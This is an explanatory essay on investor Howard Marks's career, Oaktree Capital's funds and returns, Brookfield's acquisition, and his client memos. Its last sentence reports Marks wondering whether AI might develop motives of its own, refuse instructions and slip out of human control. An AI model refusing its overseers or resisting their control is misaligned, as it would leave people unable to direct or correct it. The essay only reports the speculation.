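# Howard Marks: from Citicorp and TCW to Oaktree Capital

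## How did Howard Marks come to invest in high-yield and distressed debt?

Howard Marks (born 1946) is an American investor who made his name lending to companies that cautious lenders avoided. In 1995 he co-founded Oaktree Capital Management, an investment firm in Los Angeles. He has written memos to clients since 1990, and many professional investors read them. Warren Buffett has said they are the first thing he opens in his mail, a remark that the radio host Barry Ritholtz (2019) quoted to Marks in *Transcript*.

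### Wharton, Chicago and the missed job

Marks expected to become an accountant, like his father. He told the Los Angeles Business Journal that he came across finance at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and switched to it. He graduated in 1967. He still repeats a lesson from his first course there, in 1963, that the outcome of a decision doesn't show whether it was a good one, since many good decisions fail and many bad ones succeed. In the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Money, Nerve, and a Lucky Birthday*, he uses it to explain why Oaktree does not pay its analysts according to whether their picks went up.

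Marks had not planned on graduate school, but the Vietnam War gave him a reason to stay a student. Harvard rejected him because he lacked work experience, so he went to the University of Chicago, where he earned an MBA in 1969. In *Getting Lucky*, a memo about the role of chance in his career, Marks (2014) counts this as good fortune because Chicago had started teaching a new theory of finance only a few years earlier.

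The efficient-market hypothesis was central to that theory. According to the hypothesis, prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably beat the market without taking more risk. If a bond were plainly worth more than its price, investors would buy it until the price rose to match its value. After that, only new information could move the price, and nobody can know that information in advance. Under this hypothesis, an investor can still earn more than the average, but only through luck or by taking extra risk. A student who fully accepted the idea would have seen little point in looking for underpriced securities, which Marks went on to do for a living. He responded to the hypothesis much later, in his books.

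In 1969, Marks still had no clear idea of a career. He interviewed for seven jobs in seven fields, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and wanted the one at Lehman Brothers far more than the rest. Lehman did not hire him. About thirty years later, the firm's campus recruiter told him that Lehman had picked him, but the partner in charge came in hung over and never called him. In Advisor Perspectives' *Howard Marks on Luck and Skill in Investing* (2015), the partner instead offers the job to the wrong man. Both versions rely on one recruiter's memory. Marks tells the story because Lehman went bankrupt in 2008, and any stake he had built up there would have become worthless.

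### Citicorp and the 1978 assignment

Marks went into investment research at First National City Bank, later Citibank and part of Citicorp, largely because he had enjoyed a summer job there in 1968. Bonds had little prestige at the time, and ambitious recruits went into shares. Marks covered conglomerates and, as Simonoff (2018) notes, office-equipment makers such as Xerox. He was Director of Research from 1975 to 1978.

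The bank did its clients great harm by buying the "Nifty Fifty", the shares of some fifty large, fast-growing American companies, on the principle that no price was too high for a good enough business. An oil embargo and a recession drove the S&P 500 down 47% in 1973–74. Many of the Nifty Fifty fell much further, from 60–90 times yearly earnings to less than ten, Marks writes in his 2022 memo *I Beg to Differ*, published by KED Global. If earnings are unchanged, a fall from 60 times earnings to nine cuts the price by 85%, and a fall from 90 to nine cuts it by 90%. His frequent remark that holders lost about 90% of their money is therefore believable for the worst cases, but not for every share on the list.

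By 1978 the bank wanted to replace Marks as head of research. He asked his boss, Peter Vermilye, what he should do next, and Vermilye told him to start a fund in convertible securities. These are bonds or preferred shares that holders can exchange for the company's common stock, so they suited Marks, who knew stocks. Marks said in an earlier interview with Ritholtz that he moved to the bond department in May and launched the fund in August. The head of the department then called and asked him to find out what high-yield bonds were, because a client wanted a portfolio of them and a man in California named Milken dealt in them.

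Marks has placed that call in the summer, in August and in September of 1978. Oaktree Capital's *Commemorating 25 Years of Mastering the Market Cycle*, a company timeline, puts his first meeting with Michael Milken in the same year. The meeting is sometimes dated to 1979, but 1978 is better supported. Accounts of his move to Los Angeles differ more. Simonoff writes that Citibank asked him to go in 1978, and the company timeline has him leaving New York "shortly thereafter". Marks himself says that he moved in 1980 and that it was his own doing, because he had fallen for California on a business trip in January 1970 and spent the decade looking for a way to live there. His date is the most exact of the three and probably the right one.

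### Milken's argument for risky bonds

A high-yield bond, or junk bond, is rated below investment grade and pays more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Until 1977–78, a company without an investment-grade rating (BBB or better) could hardly sell bonds to the public. According to Oaktree Capital's *What's Going On in Private Credit*, most low-rated bonds at the time came from "fallen angels", once-solid companies that had run into trouble. Weaker companies borrowed from banks or insurers. The rating agency Moody's described a single-B bond as "failing to possess the characteristics of a desirable investment", a phrase Marks quotes in KED Global's *Sea Change*, and people who managed money for others were supposed to avoid such bonds.

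Milken, who traded and issued bonds at the firm Drexel Burnham, objected that this rule took no account of price. A risky bond is a prudent purchase, he argued, if its interest more than covers the losses an investor should expect. The expected loss depends on how many borrowers default and on the recovery, the share of a debt's face value that creditors get back after a default:

yearly return ≈ yield − default rate × (1 − recovery)

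Suppose a portfolio of such bonds, bought at face value, yields 12%. Each year 4% of the bonds default and creditors recover 40% of the money in them. The portfolio loses 4% × 60%, or 2.4 points, which leaves a return of about 9.6%. Bonds in default also stop paying interest, which could reduce the return by up to another half a point. If US Treasury bonds yield 7%, the owner of the risky portfolio still earns over 2 points more, even though he expects some borrowers to default.

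If defaults reach 12%, the loss rises to 7.2 points and the return falls to 4.8%, less than the Treasury buyer earns with no risk of default. The two investors earn the same return when the default rate equals the gap in yield divided by the share of the investment lost in a default, here 5 ÷ 0.6, or about 8.3%. Recoveries can also shrink in a bad year, because many failed companies are looking for buyers at once. If the recovery were 25%, the loss at the same 12% default rate would be nine points, leaving a return of 3%. This calculation applies only to a broad portfolio, because the owner of a single bond either earns the full 12% or takes a large loss.

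Milken also made a second argument, which Marks recalls in Chaparro's *Wall Street legend Howard Marks said one phone call changed his life*. A bond with a top rating can only get worse, whereas a single-B bond that survives will bring only good surprises. This argument is much weaker than the first because it considers only the bonds that survive. The calculation should also include those that don't, as the formula above does.

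Later figures support Milken over long periods. Marks wrote in *Gimme Credit*, a March 2025 Oaktree Capital memo, that an average of 3.5% of high-yield bonds defaulted each year from 1986 to 2024 and that holders lost about two-thirds of the money in them, which cost about 2.3 percentage points a year. High-yield bonds still returned 7.83% a year, against 5.14% for ten-year Treasurys. Oaktree sells high-yield portfolios, but those returns are for the whole market and come from the bank Barclays. The averages alone cannot rule out the efficient-market explanation that the extra 2.7 points were compensation for risk.

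High-yield default rates reached double digits in 1990–91 and again in 2001–02. The market's own success did much to cause the first wave. The businesses that sold high-yield bonds in 1977–78 had a median age of 24 years, according to Financial History (2022), although Drexel liked to say that it was opening the capital markets to young, entrepreneurial companies. Marks had therefore started out investing in fairly established borrowers. Issuers rated B or below then grew from 18.5% of the market at the beginning of 1980 to 55.5% ten years later. Yet investors had been told that default rates would peak no higher than before. Financial History reports that Moody's default rate rose from 3.78% in 1988 to 10.35% in 1990.

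A manager can try to reduce defaults by choosing borrowers carefully. In *High Yield Bonds Today*, Marks and Stone (2013) put the default rate in their own portfolios at 1.4% a year over 27 years, with about half the money lost in each default. Those losses would reduce the annual return by about 0.7 percentage points, so a portfolio yielding 5.7% would return about 5% before fees.

Marks's ten years of judging companies helped him with high-yield bonds. The price of a Treasury bond depends almost entirely on interest rates, but the holder of a high-yield bond has to judge whether a particular company will be able to pay. The bonds' low reputation also attracted him. He reasoned that if respectable investors refused to look at them, some were probably too cheap. He likes to say that Citibank lost a lot of money in the best companies in America and then made a lot in the worst, so success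 depends on what an investor pays, not on what he buys. The lesson is sound, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the shares were bought near a peak and falling interest rates in the early 1980s lifted the price of bonds of every quality. Marks gives much of the credit to timing. Fortune (2022) reports that he regards the new willingness to bear risk in the 1970s as one of only two real transformations he had seen in 53 years of investing.

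### TCW and the first distressed-debt fund

In 1985 Trust Company of the West (TCW), a Los Angeles investment firm, approached Marks because it wanted to expand into the kinds of securities he managed. He accepted and brought Sheldon Stone, who had joined him at Citibank two years earlier to analyse credit and manage high-yield bonds. Milken Institute's *Howard Marks* gives Marks's title at TCW as Chief Investment Officer for Domestic Fixed Income, though some profiles describe him as chief investment officer of the whole firm. Larry Keele joined in 1986 to manage convertibles.

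The idea of investing in distressed debt came from Bruce Karsh, who had come across the field in 1985 while working for Eli Broad, the chairman of the insurer SunAmerica. Karsh joined Marks's group in 1987 and proposed a distressed-debt fund. It began in 1988, the year Richard Masson came to lead its analysts. Marks calls it the first such fund from a mainstream financial institution. Accounts date the move to either 1987 or 1988, which seem to refer to Karsh's arrival and the fund's start, respectively.

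Distressed debt is the debt of a company in or near default, bought well below face value in the hope of a larger recovery. A high-yield investor lends at face value or close to it and hopes that no default comes. The distressed investor arrives when the damage is done, or nearly so, and works through roughly these steps:

1. A company can no longer carry its debts. Many of its lenders want to be rid of the bonds, sometimes because their own rules forbid them to hold debt in default, and the price sinks, say to 40 cents per dollar of face value.
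2. The investor estimates what the business would be worth once it had shed part of its debt, or what its assets would fetch in a sale.
3. He works out who gets paid first. Lenders with a claim on particular assets usually come ahead of ordinary bondholders, and shareholders come last.
4. If the bondholders' likely share is well above the market price, he buys, often enough to have a say in the negotiations.
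5. The creditors and the company agree on a reorganisation, in or out of bankruptcy court. The bondholders give up their old claims for cash, new debt or shares in the reorganised company, and the investor sells what he receives.

Most of the skill lies in the second and third steps. A company might owe $200 million on secured loans and $500 million on bonds. If the reorganised business is worth $500 million, the secured lenders take $200 million and the bondholders share the other $300 million, or 60 cents on the dollar. An investor who paid 40 cents makes a 50% profit. If the business is worth only $350 million, the bondholders share $150 million, or 30 cents on the dollar, and the investor loses 25%. A 30% lower company value halves the payout on the bonds because the secured lenders take their $200 million first.

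How long the case takes matters almost as much. Debt bought at 40 that returns 60 earns about 22% a year if the case takes two years, and about 11% a year if it takes four. Lawyers' fees also grow while the creditors argue, which leaves less money to repay them. Because of these delays, an investor can be right about the company and still earn no more than a holder of ordinary high-yield bonds.

Karsh's fund started at a fortunate time. In 1990, many of the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, takeovers paid for mostly with borrowed money, went into default and the high-yield market collapsed. This was a difficult test of Milken's calculation for the bonds that Marks and Stone managed, but it allowed Karsh and Masson to buy a great deal of debt at low prices. The TCW team kept buying through the recession that followed, while some competitors withdrew. Marks also wrote his first client memo in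 1990. In 1995 he, Karsh, Stone, Keele and Masson left TCW to start Oaktree.

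## How was Oaktree built, and how did Brookfield come to own it?

At Oaktree, Marks's four co-founders kept their specialities from TCW, while he looked after the investment philosophy, the clients and the direction of the firm. Oaktree's *Form S-1* (2011), the draft prospectus for its public listing, still described Marks as the chairman who kept the firm to its principles and Karsh as the president who managed the distressed-debt funds. Karsh was the portfolio manager who made Oaktree's best-known investments, although Marks became their public voice.

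The group "bolted" from TCW, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. money manager Oaktree Capital plans IPO*, but the two firms had to keep working together. The team had launched eight funds at TCW, with about $2.6 billion of client money. Oaktree (2019) reported that it continued to manage such funds as a sub-adviser until their terms ended, meaning TCW delegated the investing to the people who had just left. Clients kept the managers they had chosen, and Oaktree could include the TCW years in its own track record.

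Oaktree's first distressed-debt fund began investing in October 1995 with $771 million, almost twice the size of the team's last such fund at TCW. The firm managed $17.9 billion at the end of 2000 and $35.6 billion at the end of 2006. By 2011 it managed more than $80 billion, and its clients included 69 of the 100 largest American pension plans.

Most of the fees came from closed-end funds. In these funds, a client promises a sum, pays it when Oaktree asks, and generally cannot withdraw it during a term of ten or eleven years. While a fund is investing, Oaktree charges 1.25–1.75% a year on the whole sum promised. It also takes 20% of the profit, but only after clients have received their money back plus, typically, 8% a year.

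These terms reward a manager for raising large funds even when there is little worth buying. Oaktree instead varied the size of its funds with the supply of bargains. It raised $3.5 billion for two distressed-debt funds in 2001–02, shortly before accounting scandals and a telecoms bust sent many companies into trouble. Both funds did very well. Oaktree then capped the next one at $1.2 billion, though it says it could have raised several times that amount.

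### The fund for a crisis

Oaktree tried the same thing on a larger scale before the financial crisis. Marks told a Wharton audience that the firm raised $11 billion between March 2007 and March 2008 and promised clients not to invest it "until something happened", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. The exact figure was $10.9 billion, raised for OCM Opportunities Fund VIIb. Its predecessor had raised $3.6 billion.

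Oaktree had noticed how much money lenders were giving to weak companies, which often comes before a wave of defaults. John Frank, the firm's managing principal, said in Buyouts' *Oaktree Pays Out $3B From $10.9B Fund VIIb* that he and his colleagues felt strongly that a crisis was coming but did not know its timing or extent. Oaktree therefore held the fund back and charged no management fee on it until it began buying, slowly, in May 2008.

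Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Over the next fifteen weeks, the fund invested more than $5.3 billion, or about $350 million a week, according to the prospectus. Marks told his Wharton audience that the figure was $6.5 billion in the fourth quarter, and some accounts give about $7 billion. The larger totals probably include purchases by other Oaktree funds, although Marks spoke as if all the money came from the $11 billion. The prospectus is the better source for this fund because a company is legally answerable for what it tells investors there. The $5.3 billion is more than half of the $9.8 billion that the fund eventually drew from its clients.

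Marks has explained the decision to buy by comparing two outcomes. Nobody could work out the odds that the financial system would collapse. If it did, he reasoned, it would hardly matter whether Oaktree had bought. If it survived and Oaktree had not bought, the firm would have failed in its duty to clients who had given it money for exactly this purpose.

The argument leaves out a third case, in which the system survives but the economy stays weak for years, many companies default and creditors recover little. A buyer could then lose a lot of money, while a client who had kept cash would avoid the loss and could buy the same debt later at a lower price. So Oaktree needed another reason to think its purchases would hold up in a long slump.

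The fund bought mostly secured bank loans, which are repaid before ordinary bonds when a company fails. Suppose a company worth $1 billion before the crisis owes $500 million on secured loans and $300 million on bonds, and a fund buys the loans at 70 cents on the dollar.

| Value of the company after the slump | Loans return, per dollar of face value | Result for the loan buyer | Bonds return |
|---|---|---|---|
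| $500 million | 100 cents | 43% profit | nothing |
| $350 million | 70 cents | breaks even | nothing |
| $250 million | 50 cents | 29% loss | nothing |

The company has to lose 65% of its value before the loan buyer loses money, leaving aside interest and legal costs. If a long slump delayed payment of the full 100 cents for six years, the 43% profit would come to only about 6% a year before fees. The middle case would probably have produced a poor return, and a large loss would have required something close to the collapse that Marks had set aside. Oaktree says it knowingly gave up the bigger gains available on riskier debt, and that the loans' protection against losses gave it the confidence to buy so fast.

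This makes the purchases look more careful than Marks made them sound. He told the Wharton audience that caution and selectivity were unnecessary in late 2008 and that an investor needed only "money and nerve". A fund that bought the lowest-ranking debt equally boldly would have been far more exposed if the recovery had not come.

The two-outcome argument also suits a manager better than a client. Oaktree usually put no more than $100 million of its own money into a fund, which would be less than 1% of this one. It stood to receive a fifth of the profit, while its clients would bear nearly all of any loss. A loss could still damage Oaktree's reputation and its ability to raise later funds.

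It was essential that clients could not withdraw their money. Prices kept falling after Oaktree began to buy, and at the end of 2008 the firm made its only quarterly loss in fifteen years, when its own investments fell by $114 million. If the fund had allowed monthly withdrawals, frightened clients could have forced Karsh to sell at the same low prices at which he wanted to buy. Because the fund was closed-end, Oaktree could hold its investments and call for the rest of the money that clients had promised. Oaktree also generally avoided borrowing at the fund level, so no lender could force a sale. Three of its other funds, which allowed withdrawals after an initial period, had to be restructured during the crisis.

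### What the clients earned

The usual measure of such a fund is its internal rate of return (IRR), the annual rate at which its payments in and out balance. Gross IRR is calculated before fees and the manager's share of profit, and net IRR after them. Private Funds CFO's *Oaktree hands back $3bn from 2008 fund* (2011) reports that the fund aimed for a gross return of 25–30% or more. In March 2011 its IRR was 30.5% gross and 23.0% net.

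Those figures were provisional, because the fund still held most of its investments. Oaktree reported an IRR of 21.8% gross and 16.5% net as of June 2019. By then the fund had paid out $18.6 billion and had only $304 million left, so its final net IRR should be very close to 16.5%. That is below the original target but an excellent result for such a large fund. Based on the same figures, I calculate that investors made about $7.3 billion after all charges on the $9.8 billion they had paid in, and that Oaktree's share of the profit was about $1.8 billion.

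The extraordinary prices of late 2008, and not skill alone, must explain much of the 2008 fund's higher return, because Karsh's team earned less on the funds it ran before and after. The fund that began in 2007 had earned 7.4% a year net by June 2019, and those that began in 2009 and 2011 had earned 9.0% and 6.1%. But Oaktree had decided to put as much money into the 2008 fund as into those three combined before prices fell that far. Its decisions about fund size worked less well later, when the $5.1 billion fund that began in 2014, which was larger than the 2009 fund, had earned just 4.0% a year by 2019.

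Few of Oaktree's closed-end funds had lost money when it prepared to go public. Primack (2011), in *Oaktree IPO filing*, counted 46 such funds since 1988, none with a negative gross IRR and only two with a negative net IRR. Only 42 of them had a result, because the count included two funds that had not begun investing and two that were too young for a meaningful figure. It also excluded funds that were not closed-end. Two of these, among the three funds that Oaktree restructured in the crisis, had lost 2.6% and 11.0% a year before fees. A positive gross IRR also did not mean that clients made money. One Asian fund gained 2.4% a year before fees, but its clients lost 3.7% a year after fees.

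Many of the 42 results were also early estimates. The table below compares the net IRRs Oaktree published in 2011 with those it published for the same funds eight years later.

| Fund and the year it began investing | Net IRR, March 2011 | Net IRR, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal IV (2006) | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| Opportunities VII (2007) | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| European Principal II (2007) | 11.6% | 2.2% |
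| Opportunities VIIb (2008) | 23.0% | 16.5% |
| Principal V (2009) | 16.1% | 2.8% |
| Opportunities VIII (2009) | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| Mezzanine III (2009) | −2.9% | 9.9% |

Mezzanine III, one of the two funds with a negative net IRR in 2011, later recovered. A young fund's IRR can look bad because fees come before profits, or far too good because a quick rise in prices over one or two years produces a high annual rate that the fund cannot sustain. Until the fund sells its investments, the IRR also depends heavily on the manager's own valuations.

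A finished fund's IRR can mislead too, because it doesn't show how long the money was invested. One of the two funds from 2001–02 had a gross IRR of 57.8% and the 2008 fund 21.8%, yet each roughly doubled its money before fees. The earlier fund returned the money sooner, which left its clients better off only if they could reinvest it well. IRR also excludes money that clients have promised but not yet paid in, which they may have to keep somewhere safe but unprofitable.

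Borrowing can raise the IRR further. Suppose a fund buys an asset for $100 and sells it for $150 three years later. If clients pay at the start, they earn 14.5% a year. If the fund instead borrows the $100 for the first year at a cost of $5, clients pay $105 a year later and still receive $150. Their IRR rises to 19.5%, although their profit falls from $50 to $45. Funds do this with subscription lines, which are bank loans secured on their clients' promises to contribute money. Marks acknowledged in Oaktree's *2021 in Review* that subscription lines had lifted some of that year's returns.

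IRR is most flattering when it combines several decades of funds in one figure. In Brookfield Oaktree Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2023, the distressed-debt strategy has a gross IRR of 21.8% and a net IRR of 15.8% since 1988. At a rate of 21.8%, a dollar received after thirty years is discounted to about a quarter of a cent. The small, very profitable funds of the early 1990s therefore dominate the result, and billions of dollars in later funds can earn much less without changing it much. A client deciding whether to invest today would learn more from each recent fund's returns.

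### Going public

The founders sold part of Oaktree in stages. Long-standing clients bought about 13% in 2004 and 2006, and outside institutions bought another 16% in 2007, in a private sale that Goldman Sachs arranged. In April 2012 the firm listed on the New York Stock Exchange at $43 a unit, Oaktree's equivalent of a share.

Oaktree said it listed mainly so that the firm could outlive its founders and so that founders and employees could turn their stakes into cash. The founders kept control through units that carried ten votes each, against one for each public unit, and through the right to choose the whole board. Primack noted that Marks and Karsh each owned 15.86% before the listing.

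Oaktree was a slightly awkward public company because shareholders usually want steady growth, and a firm that raises less money when bargains are scarce cannot promise it. Oaktree managed about $120 billion at the end of 2018, and BloombergQuint's *Oaktree's Marks Left Salivating as Debt Swoon Came and Went* reports that clients withdrew a net $4 billion that year.

### The two Brookfield purchases

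Brookfield, a Canadian manager of property, infrastructure and power plants, wanted a large credit business. On 13 March 2019 it agreed to buy about 62% of Oaktree for roughly $4.7 billion. Brookfield (2019) set out the terms:

- Public holders would receive $49 in cash or 1.0770 Brookfield shares for each unit, with half the total in cash and half in shares. The offer was 12.4% above the previous day's price.
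- The founders, managers and employees would sell 20% of their own units at the same price and keep about 38% of the business.
- Marks and Karsh would keep operating control for the foreseeable future, and Marks would join Brookfield's board.
- The remaining owners could sell to Brookfield in stages from 2022, on a schedule that would not let it reach 100% before 2029.

Public holders had little say in the sale because an entity controlled by Marks and Karsh had about 92% of the votes and had promised to support it. Someone who bought at the 2012 listing gained 14% on the price over seven years, or about 1.9% a year, so most of their return came from Oaktree's cash distributions. The purchase closed on 30 September 2019 and gave Brookfield 61.2% of Oaktree.

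Over the next six years Brookfield's stake rose to about 74%. On 13 October 2025, well ahead of the original schedule, it agreed to buy the other 26% for about $3 billion. The owners of that 26% could choose cash or shares in one of Brookfield's two listed companies, but would have to hold any shares for two or five years. Brookfield expected to finish in the first quarter of 2026 (Brookfield, 2025) but completed the purchase on 3 August.

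At $49 for each of its roughly 160 million units, Oaktree was worth about $7.8 billion in 2019. At $3 billion for 26%, the whole firm was worth about $11.5 billion in 2025, or 48% more. Assets under management grew faster, from $120 billion to $209 billion, so the price Brookfield paid per dollar under management fell from about 6.5 cents to 5.5 cents.

The comparison suggests that Oaktree's value depended on more than its size, but it does not necessarily mean the founders sold their last units cheaply. A dollar under management can earn very different fees in different funds, and part of the growth came from acquisitions. Brookfield also already owned most of the firm in 2025, so it did not have to outbid anyone for control.

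Marks, who turned 80 in 2026, and Karsh are still Co-Chairs of Oaktree. Karsh also remains its chief investment officer and runs the Global Opportunities strategy, the successor to the distressed-debt funds. The strategy's latest fund closed at about $16 billion in February 2025, according to Oaktree (2025). Brookfield (2026) also lists Marks as a director of Brookfield Corporation and chair of its Investment Solutions Group, though Brookfield's *Why Experience Matters in Private Credit* (2026), from April, lists him only as "Co-Chairman, Co-Founder". Two younger executives, Robert O'Leary and Armen Panossian, run Brookfield's combined credit business day to day.

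## What do the client memos argue, and how have their judgements fared?

Marks's client memos are essays on investing. Oaktree publishes most of them free on its website, with recordings and translations, but sends some only to clients, at least at first. For example, it sent clients Marks's *Further Thoughts on "Sea Change"* (2023) on 30 May 2023 and released it to the public later, with a podcast reading. The Museum of American Finance keeps the memos in its permanent collection, according to Fortune (2026).

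Marks recalls in *On Bubble Watch* (2025) that he wrote memos for almost ten years before anyone replied. For the memos' 35th anniversary, Oaktree Capital published a selection that Marks divides mainly into lasting principles and financial events. A principle such as controlling risk is harder to judge right or wrong than a view of share prices in January 2000, which readers can check against what happened next.

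### The first memo

Marks wrote *The Route to Performance* on 12 October 1990, as an addendum to a quarterly client letter at TCW. The head of a firm whose shares had trailed the S&P 500 by 18.4 percentage points in a year had just defended himself in the Wall Street Journal by saying that anyone who wants to be in the top 5% of managers has to be willing to be in the bottom 5%. Marks disagreed, citing a Midwestern pension plan whose director he had met the month before. Over fourteen years, the plan's share portfolio had never ranked below the 47th percentile in any one year, counting from the best, and until 1990 it had never ranked above the 27th. Yet over the whole period it ranked in the fourth percentile.

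This is possible because other funds' rankings change from year to year. If funds' relative results follow a bell curve and each year's result is independent of the last, good and bad years largely cancel out, and a fund's fourteen-year average varies less than a single year's result by a factor of √14, or about 3.7. A fund that ranked at the 32nd percentile every year would then finish at about the 4th percentile over the fourteen years.

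Large losses also do lasting damage to compound growth. A portfolio that alternates between gaining 30% and losing 20% has an average return of 5%, but every two years it multiplies the money by 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04, or about 2% a year. After fourteen years it has turned $100 into $132, while a steady 5% has produced $198. As a rule of thumb:

compound return ≈ average return − ½ × variance

A bold investor can still end up with more money, but with swings of that size he needs an average return of about 7.9% a year just to match the steady 5%.

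The pension plan is much weaker evidence, because Marks picked one successful fund after its results were known. Someone arguing the opposite could have picked a bold fund that finished first. Luck alone is a poor explanation of the plan's record, because a fund with random rankings would stay at or above the 47th percentile for fourteen years only about once in 39,000 attempts. Marks credits the plan's avoidance of losers but doesn't show that this was the cause. Low costs, or a lasting preference for a type of share that happened to do well in those years, could have produced the same steady results.

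The rule of thumb holds despite the objection, and so does a more limited version of Marks's advice. He told clients that avoiding disasters was the best foundation for long-term results. That suits lenders, who collect only interest when a company thrives and may lose most of their money when it fails. It is less obviously right for shares, where one holding can rise twentyfold and make up for the losses on many others.

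### From the pendulum to the dot-com bubble

In *First Quarter Performance*, written in April 1991 after one of the best quarters his portfolios had ever had, Marks compared the mood of investors to a pendulum. It swings between euphoria and depression, spends little time at the midpoint and always turns back from an extreme. Markets, unlike real pendulums, have no fixed timetable, so an investor who is sure that prices will turn back "sooner or later" may still go broke waiting. Marks called it unrealistic to expect to predict the swings, and advised investors only to watch for extremes, adjust slightly when they see one and refuse to follow the herd.

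In late 1999, Marks thought he saw a market extreme. He was reading Edward Chancellor's *Devil Take the Hindmost*, a history of financial manias, and recognised the same behaviour in the market for technology shares. Investors were valuing unprofitable companies at large multiples of revenue, and some companies had no revenue either. His memo *bubble.com*, dated 2 January 2000, called the evidence of a speculative market overwhelming. He compared predicting an imminent fall to standing in front of a freight train, and advised clients only to view the shares very sceptically. The market peaked within three months. The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology shares, fell by 80%, and Marks finally received responses from his readers.

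### Five calls in fifty years

*bubble.com* is the earliest of five market calls that Marks (2023), in *Taking the Temperature*, went back over.

| Date | What Marks saw | What he advised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Technology companies valued on revenue or hope, as in past manias | Treat technology shares with great scepticism | The S&P 500 fell 46% and the Nasdaq 80% by 2002 |
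| Late 2004 to mid-2007 | Low expected returns, faith that house prices only rise, easy money for bad deals | Be more defensive; Oaktree sold assets and raised smaller funds | Shares rose until 2007, then fell 53% by early 2009 |
| Late 2008 | Panic after Lehman failed; a client for whom no scenario was bad enough | Buy aggressively | Prices fell further until early 2009; Oaktree's crisis fund went on to earn 16.5% a year after fees |
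| March 2012 | Twelve years of almost no return on US shares, and general gloom about them | Be positive about shares | The S&P 500 returned 16.5% a year from 2012 to 2021 |
| March 2020 | Shares down by a third in a month, forced selling, investors rushing into cash | Start buying, but keep some money back | Shares hit their low within days and passed their old peak in August |

Marks openly says that he picked the five memos, which he had sent to a Financial Times reporter, because they showed his thinking at turning points and because the calls "turned out to be right". A list of successes cannot show how often its author succeeds. Someone who calls five coin tosses in advance has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, but someone who calls ten and afterwards lists only the correct calls has a 62% chance of listing at least five. Marks gives no count of the calls that went wrong,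 but he admits to one missed chance. He did not see that Businessweek was mistaken in 1979, when it ran a gloomy article called "The Death of Equities" just before two excellent decades for shares.

A coin toss is also too easy a test for the three calls to buy. American shares have usually risen over ten years, so advice to buy them after a bad spell will probably look right eventually. Marks, writing in July 2023, also counted returns on the 2012 call only through 2021. Including the market's 18% loss in 2022 would lower the return from 16.5% a year to about 13%, which is still very good.

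The two warnings are therefore the more impressive calls, but Marks concedes that he began the second one much too early. His figures imply that the S&P 500 was at about 1,200 in late 2004. It then rose nearly 30%, to 1,549, before falling to 735. Anyone who sold shares in late 2004 came out ahead only by buying back during the slump. Oaktree did better because it was mostly lending and could raise a large fund for the crisis, which few readers of the memos could do.

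Fortune (2023) described the five calls as "prophetic predictions" that earned Marks billions. But Oaktree owned few if any technology shares in 2000, so it cannot have made much from being right about them. Marks also did not claim to see the future. In March 2020 he told clients that nobody could ever know when the market had reached the bottom, and that they should spend some of their money but not all of it. He attributes the value of the calls to their rarity. When he remarked to his son Andrew that his market calls had been about right, Andrew replied that this was because he had made five in fifty years.

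Marks's market calls are in tension with two of Oaktree's written principles, not to invest on macroeconomic forecasts and not to time the market. He answers that Oaktree keeps a usual balance between aggression and defence and departs from it only when the case is compelling. He adds that the firm doesn't sell good long-term holdings just to wait for lower prices. This is more restrained than trading in and out every month, but a firm that sells large amounts of assets because the whole market looks expensive is still timing the market, even if it does so only twice in a decade.

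In *Sea Change*, from December 2022, Marks argued that four decades of falling interest rates were over. Its sequel urged investors to move a good deal of money, in practice into credit, where Oaktree sells funds. He has been right about rates so far. On 30 October 2026 he told CNBC that the very low rates of 2009–21 had been abnormal and that he expected rates to stay near their current level (金融界, *霍华德·马克斯谈美股回调*, 2026). Lending has nonetheless returned much less than owning shares. The S&P 500 rose from about 4,200 at the time of the sequel to about 7,560 in mid-June 2026, or more than 20% a year before dividends, which no ordinary high-yield bond could match. This doesn't refute Marks, who recommended credit because its return was more certain, not because it would be the highest. But a reader who sold shares to follow his advice missed large gains.

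### The memos on artificial intelligence

In *Is It a Bubble?*, a memo on AI dated 9 December 2025, Marks (2025) asked whether investors were behaving irrationally. He said he knew no more about the technology than most general investors, so he set aside whether AI companies were spending too much.

Marks borrowed a distinction from the writers Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. Some bubbles form around a financial fad, such as subprime mortgages, and leave nothing useful behind. Others form around a real invention, such as railways, and fund tracks or cables that people keep using. Hobart and Huber think well of the second kind, but Marks replied that it destroys investors' wealth too, so a person can be right about AI changing the world and still lose money. He cited Warren Buffett's remark that only three of some 2,000 American car companies survived. He added that AI might make businesses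 more efficient without making them more profitable, if competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers.

Marks had a stronger argument about debt. Robert O'Leary, Oaktree's co-chief executive, supplied the memo's main point, that lending is a poor way to invest in a winner-takes-all contest. Suppose an investor puts $10 into each of ten AI companies, and nine fail while one grows twentyfold. A shareholder would get back $200 on the $100 invested. A lender charging 8% would get $10.80 from the winner and, if 40% of the other loans were recovered, $36 from the rest, losing more than half the money.

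The argument works less well against strong borrowers. Marks questioned whether it was prudent to buy 30-year bonds from Meta and Alphabet that yielded a percentage point or less above Treasurys. If bondholders recover 40% of their money in a default, one extra point of yield covers a default rate of about 1.7% a year, or a 40% chance of default over thirty years. That is a lot of protection on loans to two of the world's most profitable companies, unless thirty years of technological change could ruin them, as Marks may think.

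Oaktree and its parent, Brookfield, have money at stake in AI, and Marks sits on Brookfield's board. He disclosed in the same memo that Oaktree had made a few investments in data centres, and that Brookfield was raising a $10 billion fund for AI infrastructure, with commitments from Nvidia and sovereign wealth funds. His warnings about debt could have made that fund harder to sell, which is a reason to take them seriously, while his later enthusiasm for AI could only help it. Oaktree might also gain something from a bust. Marks described how new owners might buy failed data centres for pennies on the dollar, which is close to what Oaktree's distressed-debt funds do.

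Marks (2026) was enthusiastic about AI in *AI Hurtles Ahead*, his memo of 26 February 2026. He drew on a 10,000-word tutorial that he had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write for him, and he described his awe at the result. AI's autonomy had changed his mind. He argued that railways, computers and the internet helped people to do their work, whereas a user can now give an AI agent a goal and receive the finished work. He guessed that people were more likely to underestimate AI's potential than to overestimate it. He also wondered whether AI might develop motives of its own and refuse instructions, and whether people could then regain control.

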